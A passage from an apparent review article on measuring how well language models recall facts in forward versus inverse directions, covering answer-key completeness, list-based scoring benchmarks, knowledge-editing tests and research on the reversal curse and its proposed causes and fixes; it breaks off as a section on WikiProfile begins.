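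The same model scores 100% on the forward questions. It has learned every fact in both directions, so the 95-point gap comes entirely from the answer key.

The 5% holds even if the cities differ in size. A city with n recorded births produces n questions, and the model gets one of them right on average. Fifty cities therefore yield 50 right answers out of 1,000, and this ratio is the inverse functionality. This assumes the tester uses every triple. If the tester keeps only famous people, a model that also tends to name famous people will score higher.

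### Accepting any right answer

The easiest solution is to accept any answer that the graph contains. Otherwise, a test can reject correct answers. Wiland and colleagues report that for "Germany shares a border with ___", LAMA counts "Poland" as correct and "Denmark" as wrong. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) gives a similar example about the languages Barack Obama speaks, where a model that answers "Indonesian" instead of "English" gets no credit.

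The criticism is fair for any test that compares the model's first word with one stored answer. It is less fair to LAMA's original scoring, in which Petroni and colleagues removed other right answers from the ranking, though they could remove only those in their own data.

Accepting any correct answer raises the model's score in the birthplace example from 5% to 100%, but it can also make the inverse question much easier than the forward one. The table compares three imaginary models. Each can use every fact it has stored in both directions and never outputs a wrong name.

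| The model knows | Forward question | Inverse, one name in the key | Inverse, any right name accepted | Inverse, share of the full list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 1,000 birthplaces | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 birthplaces, chosen at random | 10% | 4.4% | 88% | 10% |
| one person's birthplace per city | 5% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

A model that knows one birthplace in ten, and recalls each equally well in both directions, scores 10% on forward questions. For a city with 20 people, the probability that it knows at least one of them is about 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, so it scores about 88% on inverse questions if any correct name is accepted. If the answer key lists only one name per city, it scores almost the same on inverse questions as a model that knows every birthplace.

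Only the last column matches the forward score in every row. To compare the two directions fairly on a relation like this, the tester needs to ask for the whole list.

### Asking for the full list

The usual scores for a list are precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model gives. Kalo and Fichtel give the example of Natalie Portman, who speaks five languages according to Wikidata: English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. A model that answers "English; Spanish; French; Italian" has three right answers out of four, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five languages, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 67%.

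The KAMEL probe has 234 Wikidata relations and accepts every alternative name in Wikidata, such as "USA" for the United States. The best model tested, Meta's OPT-13b, scored 17.6%, or 16.1% when alternative names were not accepted. All the models did best on questions with one answer. Their F1 scores were a little above 5% on questions with two answers and between 1% and 5% on questions with more.

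Part of this drop may be due to the prompts. Each prompt included solved examples, which often had just one answer, and this may have led the model to give too few. KAMEL also leaves out any question with more than ten answers, such as "Who was born in this city?" with its 20, because long lists take too much computing time.

When a model writes a list, it also has to stop at the right point. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, studied this with BERT, which ranks possible words for a blank but doesn't indicate how many are right. They tried getting the number from BERT first, with prompts like "Italy borders a total of ___ countries". It almost always gave a number above ten, which was usually too high. The resulting lists had 59.5% recall but only 27.7% precision. Keeping a fixed number of words for each relation worked better,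 with 50.8% recall and 54.1% precision.

The best wording can also change when the tester wants a list instead of a single answer. Of 50 prompts, "People of Canada mostly speak in ___." worked best for getting one official language of Canada from BERT, while "___ is the main language of Canada." worked best for getting all of them. Singhania and colleagues found that the best prompt changed in this way for all seven relations they tested, although for two of them the only difference was a full stop.

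Some questions, such as which countries share a land border with Fiji, have no right answer. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on 12 relations, five of which included such cases. For companies' parent organisations, showing the model that it could answer "None" raised its F1 score from 59% to 77%. But for places of death, where many of the people were still alive, an empty list worked slightly better than "None".

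GPT-3 also checked some of its own answers by judging statements like "Niger neighbours Libya" as true or false. About 61% of the answers it rejected were missing from the answer key, so roughly four in ten rejections removed a right answer. On the final test, precision rose from 78.2% to 79.8%, recall fell from 70.1% to 69.0%, and F1 barely changed.

### Current models and complete lists

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested how well newer models can produce a complete list from memory. 44 people wrote its 9,045 questions based on Wikipedia tables, and each answer has three to ten items. The questions don't come from triples or form forward and inverse pairs.

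Some questions ask for a simple list, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. Others ask for details about each item. One asks for the award nominations *John Wick: Chapter 4* received for its stunts, with the recipient and result of each. Most questions about things that can change specify a period, such as 2010 to 2024, so that the right answer stays the same.

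A program scores each reply by pairing its items with those in the answer key to maximize the total overlap in wording. A language model then judges whether the items in each pair mean the same thing. Unpaired items in the reply lower precision, and unpaired items in the key lower recall. The scores had a correlation of 0.965 with human grading of 571 replies.

The table gives F1 scores for some of the 34 models, run without extended reasoning. For the last column, the models could read the Wikipedia page that contained the answer.

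| Model | All questions | Simple lists | Lists with details | All questions, with the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | 44.5% | 24.9% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 43.0% | 22.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 22.0% | 7.3% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 37.6% |

On ListQA, GPT-5.4 scored highest without extended reasoning. Reasoning improved the accuracy of every model tested with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, was the only model to pass 50% on lists with details. The number of items had only a modest effect on accuracy. This suggests that the sharp drop on KAMEL was partly due to its prompts, although ListQA has no questions with one or two answers to compare against.

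Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the main problem is recalling the facts, not organising them. The last column supports this, since Gemma 4 31B gained 64.5 points from seeing the page. But the test can't separate facts that a model never learned from facts it could produce if asked about them one at a time. A model might correctly answer "Was 'Treasure' nominated for this award?" and still omit the song when asked to start from the award. Asking about each item separately would show how often this happens.

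ListQA has other limits as a measure of knowledge. It gives no credit for declining to answer, and 78% of its questions concern the United States. Auditors found errors in only eight of the 481 questions they checked, but they compared each answer with the Wikipedia table it came from, so a correct item missing from that table could still count as wrong.

### Narrowing the question to one answer

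A tester can avoid lists of answers by adding details to the question until only one answer is right. "Who was born in Ulm?" has many right answers, but "Which physicist with a Nobel Prize was born in Ulm?" has one, Albert Einstein.

The added details can let a model guess the answer without knowing who was born in Ulm. Many models would probably name Einstein first for "a physicist with a Nobel Prize". The tester can check by asking the question again without the city. If the model still answers "Einstein", its first answer is little evidence that it connected him with Ulm. The longer question also depends on more facts, so a wrong reply could mean that the model knew his birthplace but not his prize.

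Another option is to keep only the questions that already have a single answer, as Calderon and colleagues did with facts from Wikipedia. With triples, this works badly for relations like birthplace. If a graph lists only one person born in a village, it is probably missing the others. The filter would then select places where the graph is least complete.

Some testers leave out whole relations. To build their probe, BEAR, Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and kept 60 for the standard version and 78 for the larger one. They dropped every many-to-many relation, as well as relations whose lists in Wikidata are often incomplete, such as "made from material", where an object's entry may include only its main components. They dropped others for reasons such as the facts changing over time or the relation being too vague for a sensible template.

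This gives BEAR an unambiguous answer key, but its scores don't cover the relations it left out. BEAR's questions ask only for the tail, so it can include 46 many-to-one relations. A test that required a single right answer in both directions could keep only the other 14, which are one-to-one, and would lose more than three-quarters of the 60.

### Switching to yes/no questions

"*The Trial* is written by ___" has one right answer, but "Kafka has written ___" has many. A yes/no question, such as whether Kafka wrote *The Trial*, always has one. Xu and colleagues therefore use both open and yes/no questions when the inverse has one answer, and only yes/no questions when it has more. BAKE includes 25 relations whose inverse has one answer and 20 whose inverse has more.

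This rule makes one of their results much easier to interpret. They used AlphaEdit, a method for changing single facts in a model's parameters, on Llama 3 8B. The edited model gave the new fact 98.45% of the time when asked in the direction of the edit, but only 0.88% of the time on open inverse questions. Because each inverse question had one right answer, the low score can't be due to other right answers missing from the answer key.

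On yes/no versions of the inverse questions, the edited model scored 30.24%. The usual 50% baseline for guessing doesn't apply here, because the right answer after an edit is always "yes" and the researchers kept only cases that the unedited model got wrong. The model therefore changed its answer to "yes" in about three cases out of ten. An edit that made it more likely to say "yes" to any question would have had the same effect.

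Using yes/no questions to study direction has a deeper problem. "Was Dante born in Florence?" and "Is Florence the birthplace of Dante?" both name Dante and Florence, so a model that can produce "Florence" from "Dante" but not the reverse could answer either one. A good score therefore doesn't show that the model could have produced "Dante" from "Florence".

Zheng and colleagues choose the format separately for each question and use open questions only when there are fewer than ten outgoing edges. A rule like this can give the two directions of a triple different formats. If a tester applied the same limit to the edges arriving at a city, a triple about a person's birthplace would produce an open forward question and a yes/no inverse question. The inverse question could then look easier only because of its format.

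Their results show how much the question format can affect scores. They report the share of facts that a model got right more often than wrong over repeated questions. For facts about countries, GPT-4's share was 84.8% when all the questions were yes/no and 74.1% when about half were open. But random guessing would score 50% in the first case and 25% in the second, so the lower score is further above chance.

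### Right answers that the graph lacks

All these methods can reject a correct answer if the graph lacks the fact, and this is a bigger problem for inverse questions when many heads share a tail.

Suppose the graph in the birthplace example has only 500 of the 1,000 people, ten from each city, while the model knows all 1,000. The tester can write forward questions only about the 500 people in the graph. Each has one birthplace, so the key is complete and the model scores 100%. If the model answers an inverse question by naming one of the city's 20 people at random, even a tester who accepts any stored name will mark half of these correct answers wrong, because the graph has only ten of the 20. If the model gives the full list, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 50% and its F1 score is 67%.

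The effect depends on how many heads share the tail. Suppose that each fact is missing with probability m, that n heads share a tail, and that the graph has at least one of them, since otherwise there would be no question. A model that knows all n heads and names one at random then has an expected score of

(1 − m) / (1 − mⁿ).

If half the facts are missing, the score is 100% when n = 1, 67% when n = 2 and almost exactly 50% when n = 20. In practice the loss is probably smaller because both graphs and models tend to cover famous people better than obscure ones.

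How a tester should score a reply that isn't in the answer key depends on what they assume about facts missing from the graph. Galárraga and colleagues compare three such assumptions.

| Assumption | What a missing triple means | A reply that isn't in the key | A question with no stored answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed world | the fact is false | wrong | the right answer is "none" |
| Open world | the fact may be true or false | unknown until someone checks it | the tester can't score it |
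| Partial completeness | the fact is false if the graph has another answer to the same question | wrong | the tester can't score it |

Most of the tests described so far use the closed-world assumption, at least for replies that aren't in the key. Treating an empty list as the right answer also requires this assumption. If Wikidata has no place of death for someone, the person may be alive, or an editor may not have added it yet. In the second case, a model that gives the correct place loses a mark.

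Under the open-world assumption, the tester can report a range instead of a single score. In the example with 500 missing people, half the model's replies to the inverse questions match the graph and half are unknown, so its score lies between 50% and 100%. Checking a sample of the unknown replies by hand would narrow the range.

Partial completeness is a compromise. If a graph contains one answer to (h, r, ?), the tester assumes that it contains all of them:

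if (h, r, t) is in the graph for some t, then every true (h, r, t′) is in the graph.

Galárraga and colleagues apply this only in the more functional direction, where it is usually safe. If a graph gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace, a reply of "Munich" is wrong. They also consider it reasonable for less functional relations if the whole graph comes from one source, because such a graph usually has all of an entity's values or none.

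For inverse questions about birthplaces, the same assumption would mean that a graph listing one person born in Ulm lists everyone born there. A tester who marks unlisted names wrong is in effect assuming this. It would be safer to use the answer key only to confirm right answers and to check other names separately. A simple check is to query the graph for the unlisted person's birthplace. If the graph gives another city, the answer is wrong. If it gives no birthplace, the tester still doesn't know whether the answer is right.

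## Facts trained in one direction and asked in the other

A model may fail an inverse question because it never saw the fact in training, or because it saw the fact only in an order that suits the forward question. Researchers can't tell which from a complete answer key alone. Companies rarely publish their training data, and well-known facts appear in it many times in different wordings. For this reason, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, treat their results on real celebrities and their parents as tentative.

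To know in which direction a model has seen a fact, researchers have to teach it the fact themselves. They have trained models on invented facts and on triples from Wikidata, and have edited single facts into models that were already trained. In all three cases, the models reproduced most facts in the direction they were taught but usually failed in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse.

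In this research, direction often means the order in which the training text names the two entities. A graph may store (France, capital, Paris), but the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" names the tail, Paris, first. A model that had seen only this sentence should do well on the inverse question and badly on the forward one. Below, "reverse" means opposite to the order in training, whether or not that is the inverse direction in a graph.

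### Invented people and their works

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random to make facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that random pairing keeps the facts from matching or contradicting anything in the models' original training data.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on these facts. Thirty facts always had the name first, and another 30 always had the description first. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, making 3,600 short documents in total. The researchers tested the first two sets with ten new wordings per fact. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

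| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a model has to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name. This can't explain the 0.0% beside the 50.0%, since that reverse question asks for a name.

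A model that scores zero could still have partial knowledge, if training had made the right name more likely but not likely enough to come first. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the right name was slightly less likely than the random one.

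The researchers tried several ways to help the models, including different training settings, a dataset of 40,000 documents and a different model family, Llama, but none worked. They also trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer particular questions. The models answered more than 80% of new questions correctly when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but below 7% when it gave the answer first, a score the researchers attribute to chance.

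The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it in training. Every size of GPT-3 was given a statement in one order, along with three worked examples, and had to reproduce it in the other order. The smallest model got 96.67% right in one of the two directions, and all the other scores were 100%.

This experiment used few facts and brief extra training, so the result might not apply to a model's original training. Berglund and colleagues point to two other studies that suggest it does. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented data and also found that they failed completely when asked for facts in reverse. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training texts affect what a model writes, and found that texts with the names in the same order as the question have far more effect than texts with the opposite order.

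### Forty-six million triples

He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, ran a much larger test in which the graph defined the direction. They further trained two sizes of T5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 46 million Wikidata triples, with 10.5 million entities and 2,157 relations. Each training example gave the model the head and the relation, labeled "Subject" and "Relation", and the model had to produce the tail. After training, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 81.64% on a sample of these triples.

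The test of the inverse direction used seven pairs of inverse relations. For each pair, it included 150 sampled triples whose reversed copies weren't in the training data, which made 1,050 questions in each direction. As training went on, the models recalled more of the original triples, but their scores on the inverses hardly improved.

The format rules out confusing wording as an explanation for the results, because the inverse question differs from the forward one only in the names and the relation's label. The models had also been trained on other triples that used each relation, so neither label was new to them.

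Real facts gave less control over the models' training data than invented facts do. Llama 2 had already been trained on a large part of the web, where some of the inverse facts probably appear. That should have helped it, so the lack of improvement is still good evidence of a reversal failure. The size of the failure is less certain, since any inverse question with several right answers could have been marked too strictly.

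He and colleagues also tested whether the models could combine two facts, such as a person's birthplace and the country it is in, to infer a third that wasn't in the data. Training on the triples helped with this to some extent, but it did little to help the models infer inverses.

### Facts edited into a model

In BAKE, a test by Xu and colleagues, the tester changes one fact at a time in a trained model. For example, the tester might replace "Apple developed the iPhone" with "Apple developed Windows", then ask which company developed Windows. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B with five editing methods, including AlphaEdit.

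| Method | Where the new fact goes | Same direction as the edit | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes/no question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | the model's parameters | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| ROME | parameters chosen for that fact | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| AlphaEdit | parameters chosen for that fact | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| WISE | an added memory | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
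| IKE | the prompt, with similar examples | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

IKE is the only one of these methods that keeps the fact in the prompt when the model answers, and it does far better than the rest. On Qwen3 8B, a newer model, IKE scored 48.17% on the open reverse questions, WISE scored 8.96%, and the five other methods tested all scored below 1%.

IKE still scores well below GPT-3, which was nearly perfect when given invented facts in the prompt. One likely reason is that BAKE's reverse questions already have a well-known answer. After an edit that made Hoagy Carmichael the writer of the song "Tainted Love", the model still gave Ed Cobb, the real writer, when asked who wrote it. Most of IKE's failures in a sample of 1,000 questions were of this kind. Every open reverse question in BAKE has a competing original answer, because Xu and colleagues kept only cases where the unedited model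 gave that answer.

The old answer isn't always clearly wrong, either. In one example, the edit changes (Paris, capital of, France) to (Paris, capital of, England), and the tester then asks for the capital of England. Only "Paris" counts as correct, but the edit doesn't change the model's knowledge that London is the capital of England. A model that answers "London" may be giving the better supported of two conflicting answers.

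With most methods, the probability of the new answer stayed the same or fell, though with IKE it rose. If old knowledge were the only problem, the edit should have made the new answer more likely, even if it didn't come first. So with most methods, the edit seems not to have carried over to the reverse direction at all.

### Why next-token training favours one direction

A model learns from a sentence by adjusting its parameters to make each token more likely, given the tokens before it. For "The capital of France is Paris", with each word as one token, it tries to reduce the loss

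L = −log p(The) − log p(capital | The) − log p(of | The capital) − log p(France | The capital of) − log p(is | The capital of France) − log p(Paris | The capital of France is).

The effect on the two questions follows from these terms:

1. The last term makes "Paris" more likely when "France" comes before it. This is what the forward question needs.
2. "France" is also a target, but only after "The capital of". The model learns that "France" is a plausible word there, without using "Paris" as a clue.
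3. The inverse question needs a high value of p(France | Paris is the capital of). No term in the loss contains this probability, so the sentence gives the model no direct reason to increase it.

In principle, one direction could be worked out from the other. If a model stored the probability of every pair of a head h and a tail t, Bayes' rule would give

p(h | t) = p(t | h) × p(h) / p(t).

But a language model computes the two probabilities from different prompts. It doesn't store such a table or apply this rule when it answers, so correcting one probability doesn't necessarily correct the other.

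In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of this for a simplified one-layer model, following an earlier proof by Hanlin Zhu and others. They write Y(B,A) for how strongly the input A supports the output B. Training on "A B" from left to right keeps increasing Y(B,A) but never changes Y(A,B). The probability of B after A therefore approaches 1. If all the strengths start at zero, the probability of A after B stays at 1/|V|, the chance of guessing A at random from a vocabulary of |V| tokens.

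A large model uses the same parameters for many facts, so training on a fact in one direction could in principle help the model recall it in the other. Ordinary text also states many facts in both orders, so a model could learn that seeing one order makes the other more likely. Researchers disagree about why this doesn't happen. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B.

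### The training objective

If the problem is that the model never has to predict the head from the tail during training, then training that hides words anywhere in a sentence should help. A model that has to fill the blank in "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" learns to predict the person from the work.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* with GLM, a model that can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. They fine-tuned it on the invented facts from Berglund and colleagues, then tested it on the facts that always had the name first in training. The two versions of each model differed only in their training objective.

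| Model | Training objective | Name given, description asked | Description given, name asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 2B | next token | 69.33% | 0.00% |
| GLM 2B | filling blanks | 72.00% | 88.00% |
| GLM 10B | next token | 72.00% | 0.00% |
| GLM 10B | filling blanks | 63.33% | 74.00% |

This is strong evidence that the training objective matters. The reverse scores are higher than the others, again because names are easier to reproduce exactly than descriptions. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama, which normally sees only the words to the left, to use words on both sides during fine-tuning. Its reverse accuracy rose from 0% to about 70%. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found no reversal curse in BERT, which learns by filling in blanks.

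Masked diffusion models apply the same idea to generating text. They start with every token hidden and fill the tokens in over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with three models that generate text from left to right. They fine-tuned all five on facts stated in one direction only. The table gives results for facts from T-REx, which LAMA also used, and for a set of parent-child pairs.

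| Model | Type | T-REx, same direction | T-REx, reverse | Trained from parent to child, asked for the parent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA 8B | masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

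Qwen3.5 can reason before it answers, but a 32-token limit on replies left little room for this, so its scores don't show whether reasoning would help.

Diffusion models still lose accuracy on reversed questions, especially Dream on T-REx. Jeon and colleagues suggest this may be because Dream's developers started from a left-to-right model. *DiffER* (2026) also treats the reversal curse as a problem for diffusion models, and examines whether it comes from left-to-right training or from a broader difficulty with relations.

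Jeon and colleagues argue that hiding words doesn't fully explain the better scores. Training on "A is B" can teach the model to fill in "___ is B", but the reverse question, "B is ___", puts the blank after B instead of before it. Something else must enable the model to use what it learned with the blank in one position when the blank is in the other.

Their explanation is that the model stores the link from B to A separately from the positions of the words. In their one-layer model, B at position j adds

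α(i,j) × Y(A,B)

to the score of A in a blank at position i. Y(A,B) is the stored link, which is the same wherever B appears. The weight α(i,j) is how much attention the blank pays to B, and this does depend on position. If the model also attends to B when B comes first, it can use the link it learned from sentences where B came last.

They tested this by changing only how the model represents position. The training data were ten-token sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its matching capital, and the model had to recover the lowercase letter. With learned position numbers added to the tokens, it got 11.5% right when the order was reversed. With RoPE, a common method that affects only attention, it got 43.1% right, and with ALiBi, which also affects only attention, it got 99.8%. All three versions scored at least 98% in the original order.

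The objective was the same each time, so it can't be the only cause. However, the proof covers only one layer. In LLaDA and Dream, the researchers found the signs their theory predicts, such as training steps for one direction also tending to help the other, but these signs don't establish that the same mechanism accounts for most of the effect.

### The training data

Models trained to predict the next token might also be able to answer questions in the reverse direction if their training data were different. If the data include every fact in both orders, the model no longer has to infer the reverse. A more interesting test is whether a model can learn from other facts that relations are reversible. Berglund and colleagues included 30 facts in both orders, but these weren't enough for the model to learn this.

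Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried adding training sentences called identity bridges, which contain no new facts and only link an entity to itself, as in "The name of Alice is Alice". They prove that adding such sentences to "Alice's husband is Bob" is enough for a one-layer model to learn that Bob's wife is Alice.

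A simplified case with one couple shows why. The table gives the strength of the link from each input to each output. Training on the husband fact and the two identity statements requires three of the links to be strong, which the table shows as 1. The link from Bob to Alice, x, could have any value.

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

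In this kind of model, training tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that favours simple patterns. For x ≤ 1, the norm is

√(x² − 2x + 5),

which is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1. The simplest table therefore includes the reverse link. Without the identity statements, nothing requires the two links from a name to itself to be strong, and the simplest table has zeros everywhere except for the link from Alice to Bob.

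Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 100 couples made from random names. When trained only on who the husbands were, the model named almost none of the wives correctly. With the best version of the identity data, it named about 50% correctly. Results were similar for parents and children.

The simple form "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work in this model, though, so the researchers had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" instead. If the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, this sentence comes close to training it on the reverse fact, even though it doesn't name Bob. The sentence also encourages the model to repeat whichever name it has just seen. Early in training, the model almost always answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. This error became much rarer but never disappeared.

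The method's accuracy also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. It was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only about 10% when they were three tokens long. Next-token training can therefore produce reversals with this method, but not yet dependably.

### How the model represents entities

The effect of name length suggests that the problem comes partly from how a model represents an entity. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose two causes. One is that a model may represent an entity inconsistently, so that Paris has one representation when the model reads the name and another when it is about to write it. The model then can't use what it learned about Paris as an answer when Paris is in the question.

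The other is entanglement, where learning about one entity disturbs what the model stores about another. Suppose that a and b are the representations of two people with similar names, and that the names activate the patterns α and β in the layer below. Wang and Sun show that one training step changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) ∂L/∂b,

where η is the size of the step and L is the loss. The part with ∂L/∂a is the change that would improve the representation of a. The part with ∂L/∂b was meant for the other person, and it grows with the overlap α · β between the two patterns.

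To test the idea, they removed names and gave each entity and relation its own learnable list of numbers. They trained ordinary left-to-right models on six pairs of inverse relations. The models saw every fact about some entities in both directions, but saw facts about the others in only one direction and had to predict the reverse. They predicted it well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 would mean that the right answer always came first. The figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's best result on the test questions after up to three million training steps.

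Next-token training therefore can't be the whole cause, since these models used it and succeeded. When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, they needed a different design, which predicts an entity's internal representation instead of its name. This design also learned to reverse facts, but did worse as more entities shared a first or last name. That fits the entanglement account, although the design requires someone to specify where in the model each entity's representation is.

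Lv and colleagues' results limit this account. The task involved ordinary names whichever way GLM was trained, yet GLM still succeeded when it was trained to fill in blanks. The simplest way to combine the two explanations is that names make reversal difficult for a left-to-right model, and training on blanks avoids the difficulty by making the head entity a prediction target.

### One stored fact or two

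A model that answers in both directions might store a single fact that it can use either way, or it might store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked for evidence of which happens in models trained to fill in blanks. Some were BERT-like models, and others were left-to-right models that saw each sentence first with blanks and then in full.

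Most facts in the training data appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still scored close to 0% on the test facts in reverse, even with a dataset of 39,800 training sequences in which only 200 facts lacked a reversed copy. This result seems to conflict with Wang and Sun's success on entities without names. The experiments differ in several ways, including the number of entities and the random tokens that Coda-Forno and colleagues put around each fact. It isn't clear which difference matters.

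Training with blanks worked better, but only if it sometimes hid the entity that the reverse question would ask for.

| Dataset | BERT-like model | Left-to-right model with blanks | That entity never hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple invented relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The drop to 0% means that seeing words on both sides isn't enough. The model has to be trained to produce the head from the tail, as the account based on the loss predicts.

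Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations just before they answered in each direction. If a model had a single representation of a fact, the two sets of activations should have been more alike than those for unrelated facts, but they weren't especially close. The researchers also looked for a consistent difference between the activations for a fact and those for its reverse, just as "king" minus "man" resembles "queen" minus "woman" in some models. A simple classifier couldn't reliably tell these differences from those between a fact and certain other facts. In the left-to-right model, it couldn't even tell them from differences between unrelated facts.

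They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence is indirect, since the comparison averaged over only 20 facts and the classifier could detect only linear patterns. A more complicated connection could still exist.

This conclusion fits better with Jeon and colleagues' theory than it may seem. Their model uses the same link, Y(A,B), to fill in "___ is B" and "B is ___", where A is missing in both. When B is missing, it uses a different link, Y(B,A). Filling in blanks trains both links, so the model can answer in both directions without having one fact that covers them.

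### When the reversed sentence doesn't follow

Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse partly as a failure of logic, since identity is symmetric and "A is B" therefore implies "B is A". *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that this rule rarely applies to ordinary sentences. For example, swapping the two illnesses in "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" changes the meaning. Language models learn from sentences like these, so perhaps we should not expect them to reverse a sentence automatically.

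The objection is right about the wording "A is B". "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that every city is Paris, and a model that reversed all such sentences would learn many falsehoods. But the objection does little to weaken Berglund and colleagues' main experiment, where each description was meant to fit only one person. If Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", she is the right answer when a model is asked who directed it. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* accepts that it may be reasonable to expect truly symmetric knowledge to be reversible. The objection also doesn't explain why GPT-3 reversed the same kind of sentence almost perfectly when the sentence was in the prompt.

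Jeon et al. and Lv et al. avoid the problem by defining the reversal curse in terms of the inverse relation, so the answer to a reverse question must follow from the training fact.

A test can be too strict if the reverse question has several right answers. "Napoleon's native language was Corsican" doesn't imply that he was the only native speaker, so a model trained on that sentence shouldn't be marked wrong for naming another one. It would be fairer to check whether training made "Napoleon" more likely than a random name, as Berglund and colleagues did with their invented people.

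A high reverse score can also be misleading if the model has linked two names without learning how they are related. The letter sequences in Jeon and colleagues' one-layer test contain no relation, so a model can get full marks by returning the partner of whatever letter it sees. With real relations, this would cause mistakes. After training on "Ben's parent is Ana", a model should answer "Ben" when asked for Ana's child, but not when asked for Ana's parent. Asking both questions would show whether it had learned the inverse relation or only linked the names.

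## Forward and inverse questions put to current models

A model can also fail an inverse question about a real fact because one of the names is obscure. Researchers can seldom tell whether this is the reason, since they rarely know how often, or in what order, the names appeared in a released model's training data.

### Celebrities and their parents

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mothers and fathers of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for the child in each pair, with prompts such as "Name a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" (Tom Cruise's mother). GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs. If a graph stores (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), asking for Cruise's mother is the forward question and asking for Pfeiffer's child is the inverse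 question.

A parent can have several children, so GPT-4 could correctly name the celebrity's sibling instead. To allow for this, the researchers asked each inverse question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity appeared at least once. Counting each reply separately, the average success rate was 28%.

The 33% covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so GPT-4's forward score on those pairs is necessarily 100%. Comparing 100% with 33% would therefore exaggerate the gap. The 79% covers all the parents, so it avoids this selection bias.

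GPT-4 may also have withheld some answers, because the prompt allowed "I don't know" and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private people. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The more serious weakness is that the training data is unknown. Most texts that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer are probably about her son and name him first. The test therefore can't separate the effects of the question's direction, the order of the names in the training text, and the parents' obscurity.

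### WikiProfile

The main recent evidence comes from WikiProfile, which Calderon and colleagues published in February 2026. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers asked 13 models from OpenAI and Google these questions, with and without thinking (writing out some reasoning before answering).

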